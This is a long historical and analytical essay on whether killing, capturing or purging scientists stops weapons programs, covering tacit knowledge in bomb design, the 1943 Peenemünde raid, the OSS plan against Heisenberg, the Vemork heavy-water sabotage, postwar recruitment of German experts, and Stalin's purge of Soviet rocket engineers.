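# Killing or removing scientists to stop weapons and technology programs

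## What a program loses when it loses a scientist

Since the 1940s governments have tried to stop other countries' weapons programs by killing, capturing, threatening or hiring away the people who work on them. A few violent movements have used similar methods against civilian researchers, and some governments have emptied their own laboratories through purges and arrests. These cases raise the question of whether losing its experts stops a program or only delays it. A program here means an organized effort to build a technology, made up of people, materials, facilities, records, money and political backing. It is stopped if it ends without producing the technology, and delayed if it produces the technology later than it otherwise would have. The question is current because Israel killed at least 14 nuclear scientists in its June 2025 attack on Iran.

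### Forms of removal and the effects claimed for them

Removal means taking a person out of a program by killing, capture, arrest, intimidation, dismissal or hiring away. The political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark use a narrower term, scientist targeting, for capturing, threatening, injuring or killing scientists to keep an adversary from getting weapons of mass destruction. Their data, described in Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, cover nearly 100 instances from 1944 to 2025 in which at least four countries targeted people working on nine national nuclear programs.

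What a government does to its own experts can matter as much as foreign attacks. Hecker and Milani point out in *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists* that these scientists have faced intimidation and prison by their own state as well as assassination attempts from outside. Some losses are more permanent than others. A prisoner may return to work, and a frightened engineer may stay in his job but do less. Someone who takes a job abroad may take his knowledge to a rival.

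Supporters of removing scientists claim it has three effects. First, the program loses expertise, and the person's work stops until somebody else can do it. Second, fear may lead colleagues to resign, students to choose a different field and foreign suppliers to back out. Third, the removal signals to the government in charge that an adversary knows its program well and will go to great lengths to end it, so the leadership may decide the project isn't worth continuing.

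Jordan and Whitlark warn that an attack can turn dead scientists into martyrs, rally the public and strengthen a government's desire for the weapon, so a killing could set a laboratory back yet leave the program with more money and support. An assassination also sends an ambiguous signal. Tobey (2012), in *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets*, argues from past plots that states resort to such attempts out of desperation, when they see no military or diplomatic way to deal with a threat to their existence. A government that sees an assassination as a sign of desperation has some reason to hold out.

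How much fear and signals achieve depends on the politics of each case. The effects of lost expertise are easier to generalize about, because scholars have studied what kind of knowledge a weapons program needs and where it is held.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi gave the standard account in a 1995 paper, "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons", which MacKenzie reprinted almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996). Explicit knowledge is information or instruction that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store, copy and send to strangers. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has fully put into words, and that perhaps nobody could. Their everyday example is riding a bicycle. Most people who can ride one could not write down how, and they teach their children by showing them and letting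 them practice.

The knowledge a program loses with a scientist can be a small detail, as a case from Iran shows. Iranian engineers had the parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium by raising its share of the isotope uranium-235 to make fuel for reactors or bombs. But many of the machines went out of balance and destroyed themselves. According to *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007), the engineers eventually found that technicians had assembled the rotors with bare hands and left traces of sweat on them. They lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks before they found the cause.

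That lesson fits into a sentence once somebody has learned it, but nobody had written it down for the Iranians. MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition covers both this kind of knowledge and knowledge that nobody can write down. The difference matters a great deal to a program that loses people. Good notes and a careful handover preserve what can be written down, but the rest survives only if the person has already trained somebody.

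MacKenzie and Spinardi drew their evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge from three places, beginning with Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. By early 1943 physicists had essentially worked out the idea of the bomb, and many thought it would be easy to turn into a weapon once the material was available. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, wrote in 1942 that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory called for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later its technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but much came from practical engineering that the physicists had not foreseen.

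They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s, designers used computer programs of up to a million lines but did not trust the programs alone. One designer called a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25 percent of it. Designers also relied on what they called judgment, a feel for which parts of a calculation to believe. One man had tried to write this down in a classified textbook and given up. A newcomer with a background in the relevant physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Estimates of the number of good designers in the United States in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to seventy.

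The laboratories were resisting a ban on nuclear tests at the time, and some of this testimony helped their case by claiming that computers could not replace experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but reply that even the minority of laboratory staff who favored a ban did not deny the role of judgment. A more serious limit is that nearly all the people they interviewed had spent their careers on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error, while a first bomb is cruder and leaves more room for error.

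The third body of evidence concerns programs that tried to repeat what others had done, so it bears more directly on removal. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the first American bomb. The Soviet team took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, said that his people "had to do all the same calculations and experiments". Britain had more than twenty veterans of Los Alamos, who wrote a manual from memory because they had left their papers behind, but copying the bomb still took five years. Britain initially planned for fewer than 400 staff at its atomic research establishment, but by the start of 1952 the program employed over 5,000, not counting industrial workers. According to American officials, Pakistan received a proven design from China and needed several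 years to master it.

Cleared staff at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, could read everything Los Alamos had on file. Livermore's first two tests still failed in 1953, partly because the designers had chosen to try something new.

The same record also shows that a program can succeed without experienced designers. So far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, the first tests of the overseas programs all succeeded, and the Soviet, French and Chinese teams had no significant personal contact with anyone who had designed a bomb before. They took about four, five and nine years respectively, including the time needed to produce the nuclear material. This puts a rough upper limit on the value of experienced designers. A large industrial state that lost all of them would be roughly where those three countries started, but it would still have its plants, files and junior staff.

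### Whether a weapon can be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the world could, in a sense, "uninvent" the bomb. Skills decay without practice, and they die out if no new generation learns them. If nobody designed or produced nuclear weapons for long enough, perhaps about two generations, the tacit knowledge might vanish. Anyone who wanted the weapons again would then have to reinvent them with only documents and old hardware to go on.

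They hedged the claim in three ways. Later builders would know that a nuclear weapon can be built, which the scientists at Los Alamos did not. They could also draw on related skills from nuclear power and conventional explosives work. And there might be a simpler route to a crude weapon that no state has bothered to try. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, applies the idea to countries that disarm, and describes a weapons complex as a network of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions that deteriorates if nobody maintains it. But he concedes that a disarmed state could probably rebuild if it made doing so a national priority, whatever the time and cost.

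Removing scientists would uninvent a technology only if everyone with the skill stopped practicing and teaching it for decades. An attack on a few people, or even a few dozen, leaves colleagues who keep working and train successors. So even the theory that values individual experts most predicts only a delay. In *The Less Apparent Component*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Dennis calls a lack of the relevant tacit knowledge a "show slower". He argues that a program without this knowledge will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but the lack is unlikely to stop it.

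### The Nth Country Experiment

One experiment seems to suggest that losing scientists may slow weapon design only modestly. In the spring of 1964 Livermore asked two young physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. The laboratory wanted to know what the next country to seek the bomb, the "Nth country", could achieve without secrets. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. According to records published by the National Security Archive (2025), the supervising committee communicated with the group only in writing, so that nobody could reveal an answer by their reaction.

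Three students designed an atomic bomb in about three person-years of work. They chose the harder of the two known types because it interested them more. After their last briefing, James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited their report, told them that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of the one at Hiroshima. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that the limiting factor was access to plutonium or uranium, not scientific know-how.

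The experiment doesn't fully support that claim. Nobody built the device. The Nuclear Museum notes that some experts doubted the group's confidence, and that the original report included a critique by two reviewers, F.S. Eby and L.S. Germain, though censors have blacked out most of the critique. The physicists also had help. According to Nautilus, when they wanted a test, they described it on paper, and anonymous bomb designers with years of tacit knowledge worked out the result and sent it back. Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

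A paper design also leaves out most of a program. The group assumed that its imaginary country already had explosives plants, machine shops and a test bunker. An appendix estimated that the reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million in 1960s money, with running costs of about $10 million a year and a staff of several hundred. The Soviet and British teams had run into much of their trouble in such plants and workshops. The British veterans could list the parts of the bomb and explain how it worked, but did not know how to make several of them.

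The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Working out a basic design takes a few able physicists and a good library, and a program can replace such physicists fairly quickly. But making the parts and judging whether they are good enough take people who have done it before. Frank seems to have agreed. He told his audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find it much harder to pass on understanding.

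### Why a loss may cause no delay

Losing a scientist may set back that person's work without delaying the whole program. Project managers use the term "critical path" for the chain of tasks that determines when a program finishes. Tasks outside that chain have spare time, so losing someone who works on them delays the program only if the setback is longer than the spare time.

Suppose a program needs 24 months to produce its fuel and 15 months to design its weapon, and does both at once. It will finish in 24 months, and the design team has 9 months to spare. Losing a designer would delay the program only if it set the design back by more than 9 months.

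| Invented case | Fuel ready (month) | Design ready (month) | Program finishes (month) | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 24 | 15 | 24 | 0 |
| Loss adds 6 months to design | 24 | 21 | 24 | 0 |
| Loss adds 12 months to design | 24 | 27 | 27 | 3 |
| Loss adds 12 months to design and bombing adds 12 to fuel | 36 | 27 | 36 | 12 |

Setbacks in design delay the program only by the months they add beyond the 9 spare months. A first loss that seems harmless may therefore leave the program exposed to a second. If the first uses up 6 of the spare months, another 6-month setback delays the program by 3 months. Had the same loss been among the fuel engineers, every month of setback would have delayed the program by a month.

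The delays caused by attacks on people and on buildings can't simply be added together. In the last row, the attack on the fuel plant causes the entire delay, and losing the designer adds nothing because the bombing has given the design team another year.

In nuclear programs, producing the fuel has usually taken longest. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that it typically required far more money and staff than weapons design. Building the American plutonium reactors at Hanford alone took a workforce that peaked at 45,000. While a program is still short of fuel, its bomb designers are therefore likely to have time to spare. Once it has a stock of bomb-grade material, its designers matter much more, because the date of the first weapon then depends on weaponization, the work of turning that material into a working, deliverable weapon.

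### Who is hard to replace

The delay from losing a scientist depends on replacement time, which is how long the program needs to restore that person's work. Replacement takes longer when the skill is rare. A university can supply another good physicist within the year, but a weapons designer of the kind MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed takes a decade to replace. Skills tend to become less rare as a technology matures. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the method biologists use to copy DNA. Each laboratory at first depended on one technician with "golden hands", but later anybody could buy a machine. Organizing ability can also be rare. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the American bomb project, had just built the Pentagon, and few people had managed anything on that scale.

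Losing a scientist can do more damage in a small group, because scientists rely partly on colleagues to judge their work. Younger designers at the American laboratories learned the trade by having older ones review their results. A group of fifty can still check its own work after losing a member, but a group of three may lose the only person able to catch the others' mistakes.

Poor records make the loss worse, because colleagues must rediscover even what could have been written down. The British had to do this after leaving their papers at Los Alamos. Secrecy adds to the problem by keeping records thin, dividing the work so that few people see the whole of it, and preventing managers from advertising a vacancy.

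But a country that trains its own scientists can refill most posts, given time. Carrigan found that countries which succeed in building nuclear weapons almost never recruit foreigners for significant parts of the work. They educate their own scientists, send some abroad for training in the early years, often under the heading of nuclear energy, and bring them home to teach others. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Jordan and Whitlark suggest that Iran may have thousands more scientists at work, which is one reason they doubt that killing some of them achieves much.

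### The program that lost no one

They conclude that removing experts may delay a program but is unlikely to end one by itself. A firmer conclusion would be hard to reach even with their data, because if a program loses its chief designer in its third year and finishes in its eighth, nobody can know when it would have finished had he lived. According to the Notre Dame International Security Center's *Targeting the Talent*, Whitlark has counted 48 killings and remarked that this is not many if the strategy works.

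Comparing programs that were attacked with programs that were not helps only to a limited extent. If Tobey is right that states turn to assassination when they see no other way out, they attack the programs that already look most dangerous, and some of these would have succeeded or failed for reasons unrelated to the attack. The removal of scientists also usually coincides with other pressure on the program, often sanctions, sabotage, bombing or diplomacy. The people who know a program's true schedule have reasons to distort it. The Israeli military called its 2025 attacks "a significant blow" to Iran's ability to get such weapons, and a government under attack would rather have the world believe that it lost nothing important.

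There is also no standard duration for a nuclear program against which to measure a delay. Almost every program has had to make its own fuel while it designed its weapon, and programs have differed widely in urgency, money and skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that no one can tell from the record how many months or years it takes to design a nuclear weapon, even in a program that loses nobody.

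## The Allies against German rocket and atomic scientists, 1943 to 1945

During the Second World War, Britain launched a raid to kill the engineers building Germany's long-range rocket, and the United States made plans to kidnap or kill the physicist Werner Heisenberg. Because the Allies then occupied Germany, read its files and questioned the survivors, historians know more about the state of these programs than about most that governments have attacked since. The rocket went into service about a year after the British raid. The atomic project had stopped short of industrial scale before anyone proposed targeting Heisenberg.

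### The raid on Peenemünde

The German army developed the V-2, the first ballistic missile used in war, at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. General Walter Dornberger ran the program, and Wernher von Braun was its technical director. The rocket first flew successfully in October 1942, and Hitler then approved production. British intelligence detected the program in spring 1943. In a report of 26 June, Air Scientific Intelligence (1943) judged that the Germans' main trouble was controlling the rocket in flight, but that Hitler still wanted it in use within months. Its analysts saw bombing Peenemünde as the only immediate countermeasure.

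On the night of 17 August 1943 the RAF sent 596 bombers to attack the German rocket center at Peenemünde. Their primary objective was to kill as many of the research and development staff as possible in their living quarters, and their secondary objective was to wreck the laboratories and the factory. Neufeld (2020), in *The Myth of the German "Wonder Weapons"*, calls the raid only a partial success. Bombs destroyed about three-quarters of the buildings on the staff housing estate but killed only about 170 of the roughly 4,000 people there, because the estate had solid air raid shelters and the soft ground smothered many of the explosions. The dead included Walter Thiel, who was in charge of rocket motors, and Erich Walther, the chief engineer of the factory. According to Defense Media Network, von Braun and most of the other important scientists survived.

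Most of the dead had no part in designing the rocket. Because target markers were misplaced, a third of the first wave bombed a labor camp at Trassenheide, killing at least 500 forced laborers. The raid also killed 18 concentration camp prisoners whom the army was using to build V-2s, according to the Mittelbau-Dora Memorial's *The Bombing of Peenemünde*. The RAF lost 40 aircraft and more than 200 airmen, more people than the raid killed on the housing estate.

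Thiel's death was the loss most likely to matter. An unsigned history on the website Weapons and Warfare calls it the only really irreplaceable one. He had supplied the decisive ideas for the V-2's motor, but he had declared its basic design finished in September 1941. By 1943 the difficulty was mass-producing the motor, which Thiel thought was still a laboratory product and too complicated for that. He was exhausted, and on the day of the raid he offered his resignation, hoping to become a university professor. Dornberger refused it, but the program might well have lost Thiel before long even without the raid. Thiel was killed that night, and Martin Schilling took over his job.

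### How long the raid delayed the V-2

People who took part in the raid or suffered it soon estimated the delay it caused, and historians have added their own estimates. The National Archives in London hold an account by John Searby, the officer who directed the bombing. Joseph Goebbels, the German propaganda minister, recorded a figure in his diary. Charles Webster and Noble Frankland wrote the British official history of the bombing campaign, and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey studied the campaign's results at the end of the war. Adam Tooze is a historian of the Nazi war economy.

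| Source of the estimate | Effect on the V-2 program |
|---|---|
| Searby | Six months' delay |
| Goebbels, 1943 | Six to eight weeks' delay, or four to eight in another version |
| Dornberger | Four to six weeks' delay |
| Webster and Frankland, 1961 | Perhaps two months' delay, counting attacks on other sites |
| US Strategic Bombing Survey, 1945 | "Not effective" |
| Tooze, 2006 | Highly successful; no figure |

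Searby's estimate is the least reliable, since he also wrote that the raid had killed 250 scientific workers, more than the total killed on the housing estate. The Survey's verdict has problems too. Its staff could not visit Peenemünde, which Soviet forces held, and they called the attacks ineffective partly because V-2 production had already moved underground. Production had moved by the time American bombers returned in the summer of 1944, but not by the British raid in August 1943, which was one of the reasons for the move. The other version of the Goebbels figure comes from *Flying Bombs and Rockets*, a chapter of an official history of the RAF, where it appears with the warning "if Göbbels' diaries are to be believed".

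The best-supported estimate of the delay is therefore four to eight weeks, and little of it seems to be due to the deaths. Test launches resumed on 6 October, seven weeks after the raid. The wind tunnel and the telemetry building had escaped damage, and nearly all the people who knew how to use them had survived. Webster and Frankland thought that losing Thiel and Walther might have made it harder to fix the rocket's many faults, but could not say how much harder.

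Moving the factory was a much bigger job. Hitler ordered production underground after the raid, and within days officials had chosen an old mine outside Nordhausen, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Wonder Weapons and Slave Labor* (2020). Tooze praises the raid because of this move, and describes transferring an order for 12,000 missiles to central Germany as a Herculean task. Earlier bombing elsewhere also contributed to the move. According to Weapons and Warfare, the army had planned to assemble rockets at two other sites as well, and Allied bombers had unknowingly damaged both that summer while attacking neighboring factories.

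The new plant, the Mittelwerk, began production in January 1944, but the first V-2s did not hit Paris and London until 8 September. The main cause of the delay was a technical fault rather than the move to the new plant. When crews in Poland first fired rockets with live warheads at targets on land, so many broke up in the air that the army had to suspend production. Dornberger's engineers eventually traced the problem to a weakness in the front of the hull, which they reinforced with a steel casing. The fault had little to do with Thiel's motors. The raid may even have helped the engineers find it, because Hitler moved most of the test firing to Poland after the bombing. Rockets fired from Peenemünde had fallen into the sea.

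The move also made the program harder to attack. In an interview for the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program*, Neufeld says that the underground plant was hard to bomb and that the Allies could not find the mobile launch crews. Concentration camp prisoners dug the tunnels and worked in them. Up to 25,000 people died in the Mittelbau camp system there, and Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 of the deaths to the V-2. The program's leaders had decided to use prisoners before the raid, but the bombing helped send them into the tunnels.

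The V-2 killed about 5,000 people between September 1944 and March 1945, or roughly 750 a month. Without the delay, the campaign might have begun two months earlier and, at the same rate, killed another 1,500. The true figure is probably lower, since few rockets would have been ready. Neufeld considers the V-2's effect on the war minor. The rocket was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city, and the Allies could kill several times 5,000 people in one night of conventional bombing.

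### The plans to kidnap or kill Heisenberg

Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate, was the most famous physicist still working in Germany. Some scientists on the American bomb project had known him before the war and feared what he might build. In October 1942 Victor Weisskopf and Hans Bethe, two physicists who had emigrated from Europe, heard that he was due to visit Zurich. Weisskopf wrote to Oppenheimer suggesting that somebody kidnap Heisenberg there, but nothing came of it. The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), America's wartime intelligence agency, later took up the idea and considered numerous proposals, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Baseball Player-Turned-Spy Who Went Undercover*. The OSS rejected them all, including one that involved a former Los Angeles policeman and a submarine.

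The Americans had some reason to think one man could matter so much, because they believed it of their own project. Groves gave bodyguards to about half a dozen of his leading scientists, and Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor, was not to walk alone in the evening. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Assassination as Non-Proliferation*, thinks Groves was right to worry. He argues that if Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence had died in 1943 or 1944, the United States probably would not have had a bomb by August 1945, since they knew a great deal that was not written down and kept up the morale of thousands. He adds that their deaths would have mattered less in 1941, when others might have taken their places, or in July 1945, when the work was nearly done.

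By 1944 the United States had better information about Germany. The Alsos mission, a unit of soldiers and scientists under Colonel Boris Pash, followed the Allied armies to find out how far German research had gone and to capture the people doing it. Moe Berg, a former baseball player working for the OSS, questioned physicists in Italy that summer. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Edoardo Amaldi and Gian Carlo Wick told him that a German bomb would take at least ten years.

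The best evidence came from Strasbourg, which the Allies took in late November. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's close colleague, had been a professor there and left papers behind. Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of Alsos, read them and concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. He was right, but he also came to believe that the Germans had mistaken a runaway reactor for a bomb. In *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990), the historian Mark Walker traces this error partly to a secondhand report that confused the weight of a reactor with that of a bomb.

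The OSS still sent Berg to Zurich, where Heisenberg lectured on 18 December 1944. Berg sat in the audience with a pistol. Accounts differ on when his orders called for killing Heisenberg. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Berg was to act if he heard that the Germans were close to a bomb, while the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says any indication that they were working on one was enough. The German project had military aims, so a candid remark from Heisenberg might have met the second condition even though no bomb was in prospect.

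Berg heard nothing alarming at the lecture or at a dinner with Heisenberg afterwards, and he left the pistol in his pocket. He probably could not have judged what he heard. He had no training in physics, and his biographer Nicholas Dawidoff thinks Berg's German was rusty. He probably relied on the facial expressions of the physicists around him.

Tobey counts this plan among his examples of desperation, but that description fits 1942 better than December 1944. By then the Allies had liberated most of France, were bombing Germany at will and had read Weizsäcker's papers. Heisenberg was in danger mainly because American officials could not entirely rule out that they had missed something, and because killing him seemed to require few resources.

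### Capture and internment

Alsos reached the remaining German laboratories in April 1945. Pash's men found a test reactor in a cave at Haigerloch, in southwestern Germany, dismantled it and wrecked the site. *The Secret World War II Mission to Kidnap Hitler's A-Bomb Scientists* (Williams, 2019) recounts that they rounded up 25 scientists at a converted textile mill two days after entering enemy territory. The prisoners had claimed to have destroyed their research files, but under questioning they admitted that the papers were in a sealed drum at the bottom of a cesspool. Heisenberg had left for the Bavarian Alps a week earlier. Pash found him with his family in a mountain cabin on 2 May, two days after Hitler's suicide.

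The Germans had no program left to delay. Pash's superiors wanted the scientists partly to keep them and their research out of Soviet hands. Capture also let the Allies find out what these men knew, which a killing in Zurich would have prevented.

From July 1945 British intelligence held ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and recorded their conversations with hidden microphones. When they heard about Hiroshima on 6 August, Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news. That night he told Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of nuclear fission, that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235, many times the real figure. About a week later he gave his colleagues a lecture with a much better estimate. The British government released the transcripts in 1992, and historians still disagree about them. Some believe his first estimate proves that he had never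 understood the bomb. Others think he had never worked out the figure carefully because nobody had asked him to build a bomb, and they point to how quickly he corrected himself.

The ten men went back to Germany in January 1946. Most resumed their careers, and Heisenberg again led a physics institute.

### Why the German project was far from a bomb

Goudsmit and Heisenberg argued for years about why Germany had failed to build an atomic bomb. Goudsmit blamed Nazism, which he thought had caused complacency, political interference and hero worship, and he accused the physicists of basic errors. Heisenberg implied that he and his circle had steered the research away from weapons out of conscience. Robert Jungk's popular history *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1958) spread Heisenberg's version widely.

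Walker rejects both explanations. The German scientists knew that plutonium could serve as an explosive and that a bomb would rely on fast neutrons. By the end of 1941 they had shown that a reactor was feasible, at almost the same time as their American and British counterparts. A 150-page report then recommended that Army Ordnance, the German army's weapons office, take the work to an industrial scale. Army Ordnance refused because a bomb was a distant prospect, the invasion of the Soviet Union had stalled, the United States had entered the war, and the army needed its men and materials for weapons it could use soon. Nobody reopened the decision. Walker finds no documents to support the claim that the physicists held back out of conscience, and he asks why they would have needed to prevent something they knew could not happen before the war ended.

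The project therefore stayed in the laboratory while the Americans built factories and towns. According to Neufeld, even with a finished design and a working reactor, Germany would still have needed huge plants to separate uranium isotopes, and it was very unlikely to have built them under Allied bombing. Germany had also lost some of its best scientists because the government dismissed Jewish scientists from 1933 onwards. But the decision that stopped the bomb was about money, labor and time, and army officials made it months before Weisskopf wrote his letter.

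Heisenberg was also less important than his enemies supposed. He did not head even the main physics institute in Berlin until July 1942, though Smithsonian Magazine calls him the director of the Nazi nuclear program. Army Ordnance had spread the research over institutes in Hamburg, Leipzig, Heidelberg and Berlin, and its own station at Gottow. Walker considers Paul Harteck, a physical chemist in Hamburg, perhaps the most effective member of the project. He also counts Hahn among its leading scientists, whereas Williams writes that Hahn took no part. Walker thinks that after the war Goudsmit and Heisenberg both exaggerated Heisenberg's role. Their accounts suited a common belief among scientists that progress comes from a few great minds.

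Killing Heisenberg might even have helped the German uranium project a little. Late in the war he insisted on finishing experiments with flat layers of uranium, while Kurt Diebner's group at Army Ordnance wanted to move on to a lattice of uranium pieces hanging in heavy water. Walker thinks Heisenberg's insistence may have held back progress toward a self-sustaining reaction.

Historians can judge the assassination plan without settling the older quarrel about Heisenberg, because his death would have stopped nothing on any of the three accounts. If Goudsmit was right, Heisenberg was leading his colleagues toward an approach that would not work. If Heisenberg was telling the truth, he was slowing them down. On Walker's account, the army had ended the prospect of a German bomb three years before Berg went to Zurich. Wellerstein's argument about Oppenheimer does not apply to Heisenberg, because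 it depends on a crash program with a few people at its center, and Germany had neither.

### Heavy water

The Allies also attacked one of the project's materials, heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. Either graphite or heavy water would work. Walker shows that Army Ordnance officials chose heavy water because pure graphite seemed too expensive and a graphite reactor would need far more uranium. Heisenberg later blamed the German failure partly on a colleague, Walther Bothe, whose measurements had made graphite look useless. But another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had found the mistake, and Army Ordnance knew about it.

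That choice made the project dependent on a single supplier. The company Norsk Hydro made heavy water at Vemork in occupied Norway, and the Germans ordered it to raise its output from 20 liters a year to a metric ton. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos trained in Britain destroyed the plant's heavy-water equipment without killing anyone. Production resumed within months. American bombers attacked the plant in November, killing Norwegian civilians, and the Germans decided to move what remained to Germany. In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry that was carrying it, killing 14 Norwegians and four Germans.

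The German atomic project had several first-rate physicists in different cities, any of whom could have carried on if another had died, but it had no other large source of heavy water. It remained short of heavy water until the end of the war. Its last reactor, in the Haigerloch cave, came close to a self-sustaining reaction but had too little uranium and heavy water to achieve one.

The attacks on Vemork delayed a laboratory experiment rather than a German bomb. A small working reactor would have been a scientific success, but making enough plutonium for a weapon would have taken far larger reactors and a plant to extract it, as at Hanford. The army had already refused to pay for work on that scale. Still, the attacks delayed the experiment more surely than killing a physicist would have, because the project could replace a physicist more easily than its heavy water.

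### German specialists after the war

After Germany surrendered, its former enemies competed to hire or seize its experts. The American program, Project Paperclip, had brought at least 1,000 German and Austrian scientists, engineers and technicians to the United States by the 1960s. Von Braun's rocket team got most of the publicity but made up only about a fifth of them, Neufeld says in his interview with the National WWII Museum. Several members of the team had worked under Thiel. American officials covered up the links between von Braun's group and the slave labor at the Mittelwerk. The team went on to launch the first American satellite and design the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon.

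The Soviet Union gave its recruits less choice. In October 1946 its forces put more than 2,000 German specialists and their families on trains to the east in a single operation. Soviet managers had the rocket engineers pass on what they knew, then kept them away from the main program and sent most of them home in the 1950s. France also took rocket engineers, and some Germans later worked for Egypt.

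Neufeld estimates that German rocket technology brought forward the intercontinental missile and the space launcher by as much as ten years. This figure covers the technology as a whole, including captured rockets and drawings, so only part of it is due to the people. Both superpowers also had their own rocket groups before the Germans arrived. Still, ten years is much longer than the raid on Peenemünde delayed the V-2, which was probably two months at most. The engineers who survived the bombing helped the countries that took them in more than their deaths would have helped Britain in 1943.

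German experts helped the Soviet nuclear program more than the American one. Nikolaus Riehl, an industrial physicist who had helped interest the German army in fission in 1939, later produced pure uranium metal for the Soviet project. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, helped develop a centrifuge for enriching uranium. The Soviets released him in 1956 without his notes, and he rebuilt the machine from memory at the University of Virginia. Pakistan and Iran later enriched uranium with centrifuges derived from that design.

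## Governments that purged their own scientists: Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China

A government can target its own scientists more easily than a foreign enemy can, because it knows their names and duties and can arrest them at home. The British raid on Peenemünde, by comparison, missed most of the engineers who mattered to the V-2. Stalin's secret police, the NKVD, arrested Soviet rocket engineers and physicists in 1937 and 1938. Thirty years later, the people building China's bombs and missiles suffered in the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign of 1966 to 1976 against supposed class enemies.

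Both governments still wanted their weapons, and both weapons programs survived the purges. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and launched the first satellite in 1957. China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and launched a satellite in 1970. Perhaps a program can survive heavy losses if the state wants the result badly enough, or perhaps these programs survived because the persecutors spared the few people they could not do without.

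### The purge of the rocket institute

The Reactive Scientific Research Institute, or RNII, opened in Moscow in 1933. It combined a military laboratory that made solid-fuel rockets for the artillery with a club of enthusiasts who had built small liquid-fuel rockets in a wine cellar and talked of flying to Mars. The institute's patron was Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky. The NKVD arrested him in May 1937 and shot him in June, and anyone he had helped came under suspicion.

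In November the police arrested Ivan Kleimenov, who had directed the institute until that summer, and his deputy Georgy Langemak, its leading designer of solid-fuel rockets. Langemak confessed under torture and named Valentin Glushko, the best engine designer, as a fellow conspirator. The NKVD shot Kleimenov and Langemak in January 1938. It arrested Glushko in March, after a meeting at which all but one of his colleagues denounced him. In June it arrested Sergei Korolev, who led the work on winged missiles and a rocket plane. One charge against Korolev was that he had destroyed the rocket plane, which was standing undamaged in the institute's hangar.

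The institute's own staff supplied much of the evidence. Four senior engineers signed a letter against Korolev, and Andrei Kostikov, who helped the police build their cases, went on to run the institute. According to HistoryNet, about half a dozen specialists were denounced along with Korolev. Two others who had worked in the wine cellar, Mikhail Tikhonravov and Yuri Pobedonostsev, kept their jobs, and nobody has established why.

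Survival depended a lot on luck. Korolev had been Kleimenov's first deputy until they quarreled and Langemak replaced him. Losing the post probably saved Korolev's life. A court sentenced him to ten years, and he reached a gold mine in Kolyma, in the far northeast, in August 1939. Of the 600 prisoners in the camp when he arrived, 200 were alive when he left that December, and he had lost half his teeth to scurvy. His mother and two famous pilots had petitioned for him, and Lavrentiy Beria, the new head of the NKVD, reopened the case because he wanted to look humane.

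### Soviet rockets before the war

Langemak's death did not stop the development of his rockets. The army later fired them in salvoes from trucks, and soldiers called them Katyushas. The encyclopedia entry *Reactive Scientific Research Institute* dates the finished truck-mounted weapon to August 1939, nineteen months after his execution. In *New postwar branches of defence industry (1)* (2000), the economic historian Mark Harrison judges rocket artillery the only part of the field in which the Soviet Union led the world.

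Liquid-fuel rockets did much worse. Korolev's rocket plane was ready for flight tests in 1938, but it did not fly until 1940, and then with a weaker engine that another designer had adapted from one of Glushko's. It managed 110 seconds at 140 kilometers an hour. The project had lost both of its leading designers and had been delayed by about two years.

Harrison attributes only part of the delay to the arrests. Officials had suspended work on the rocket plane a few days before the police arrested Korolev, apparently to save resources for weapons the army could use soon. They also suspected him and his friends of spending defense money on dreams of space travel, and Harrison thinks there was some truth in that. The arrests and the cuts are hard to separate because both came partly from official impatience with expensive work that had no early military use. By one account, the charges against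 Korolev included a "criminal lack of results".

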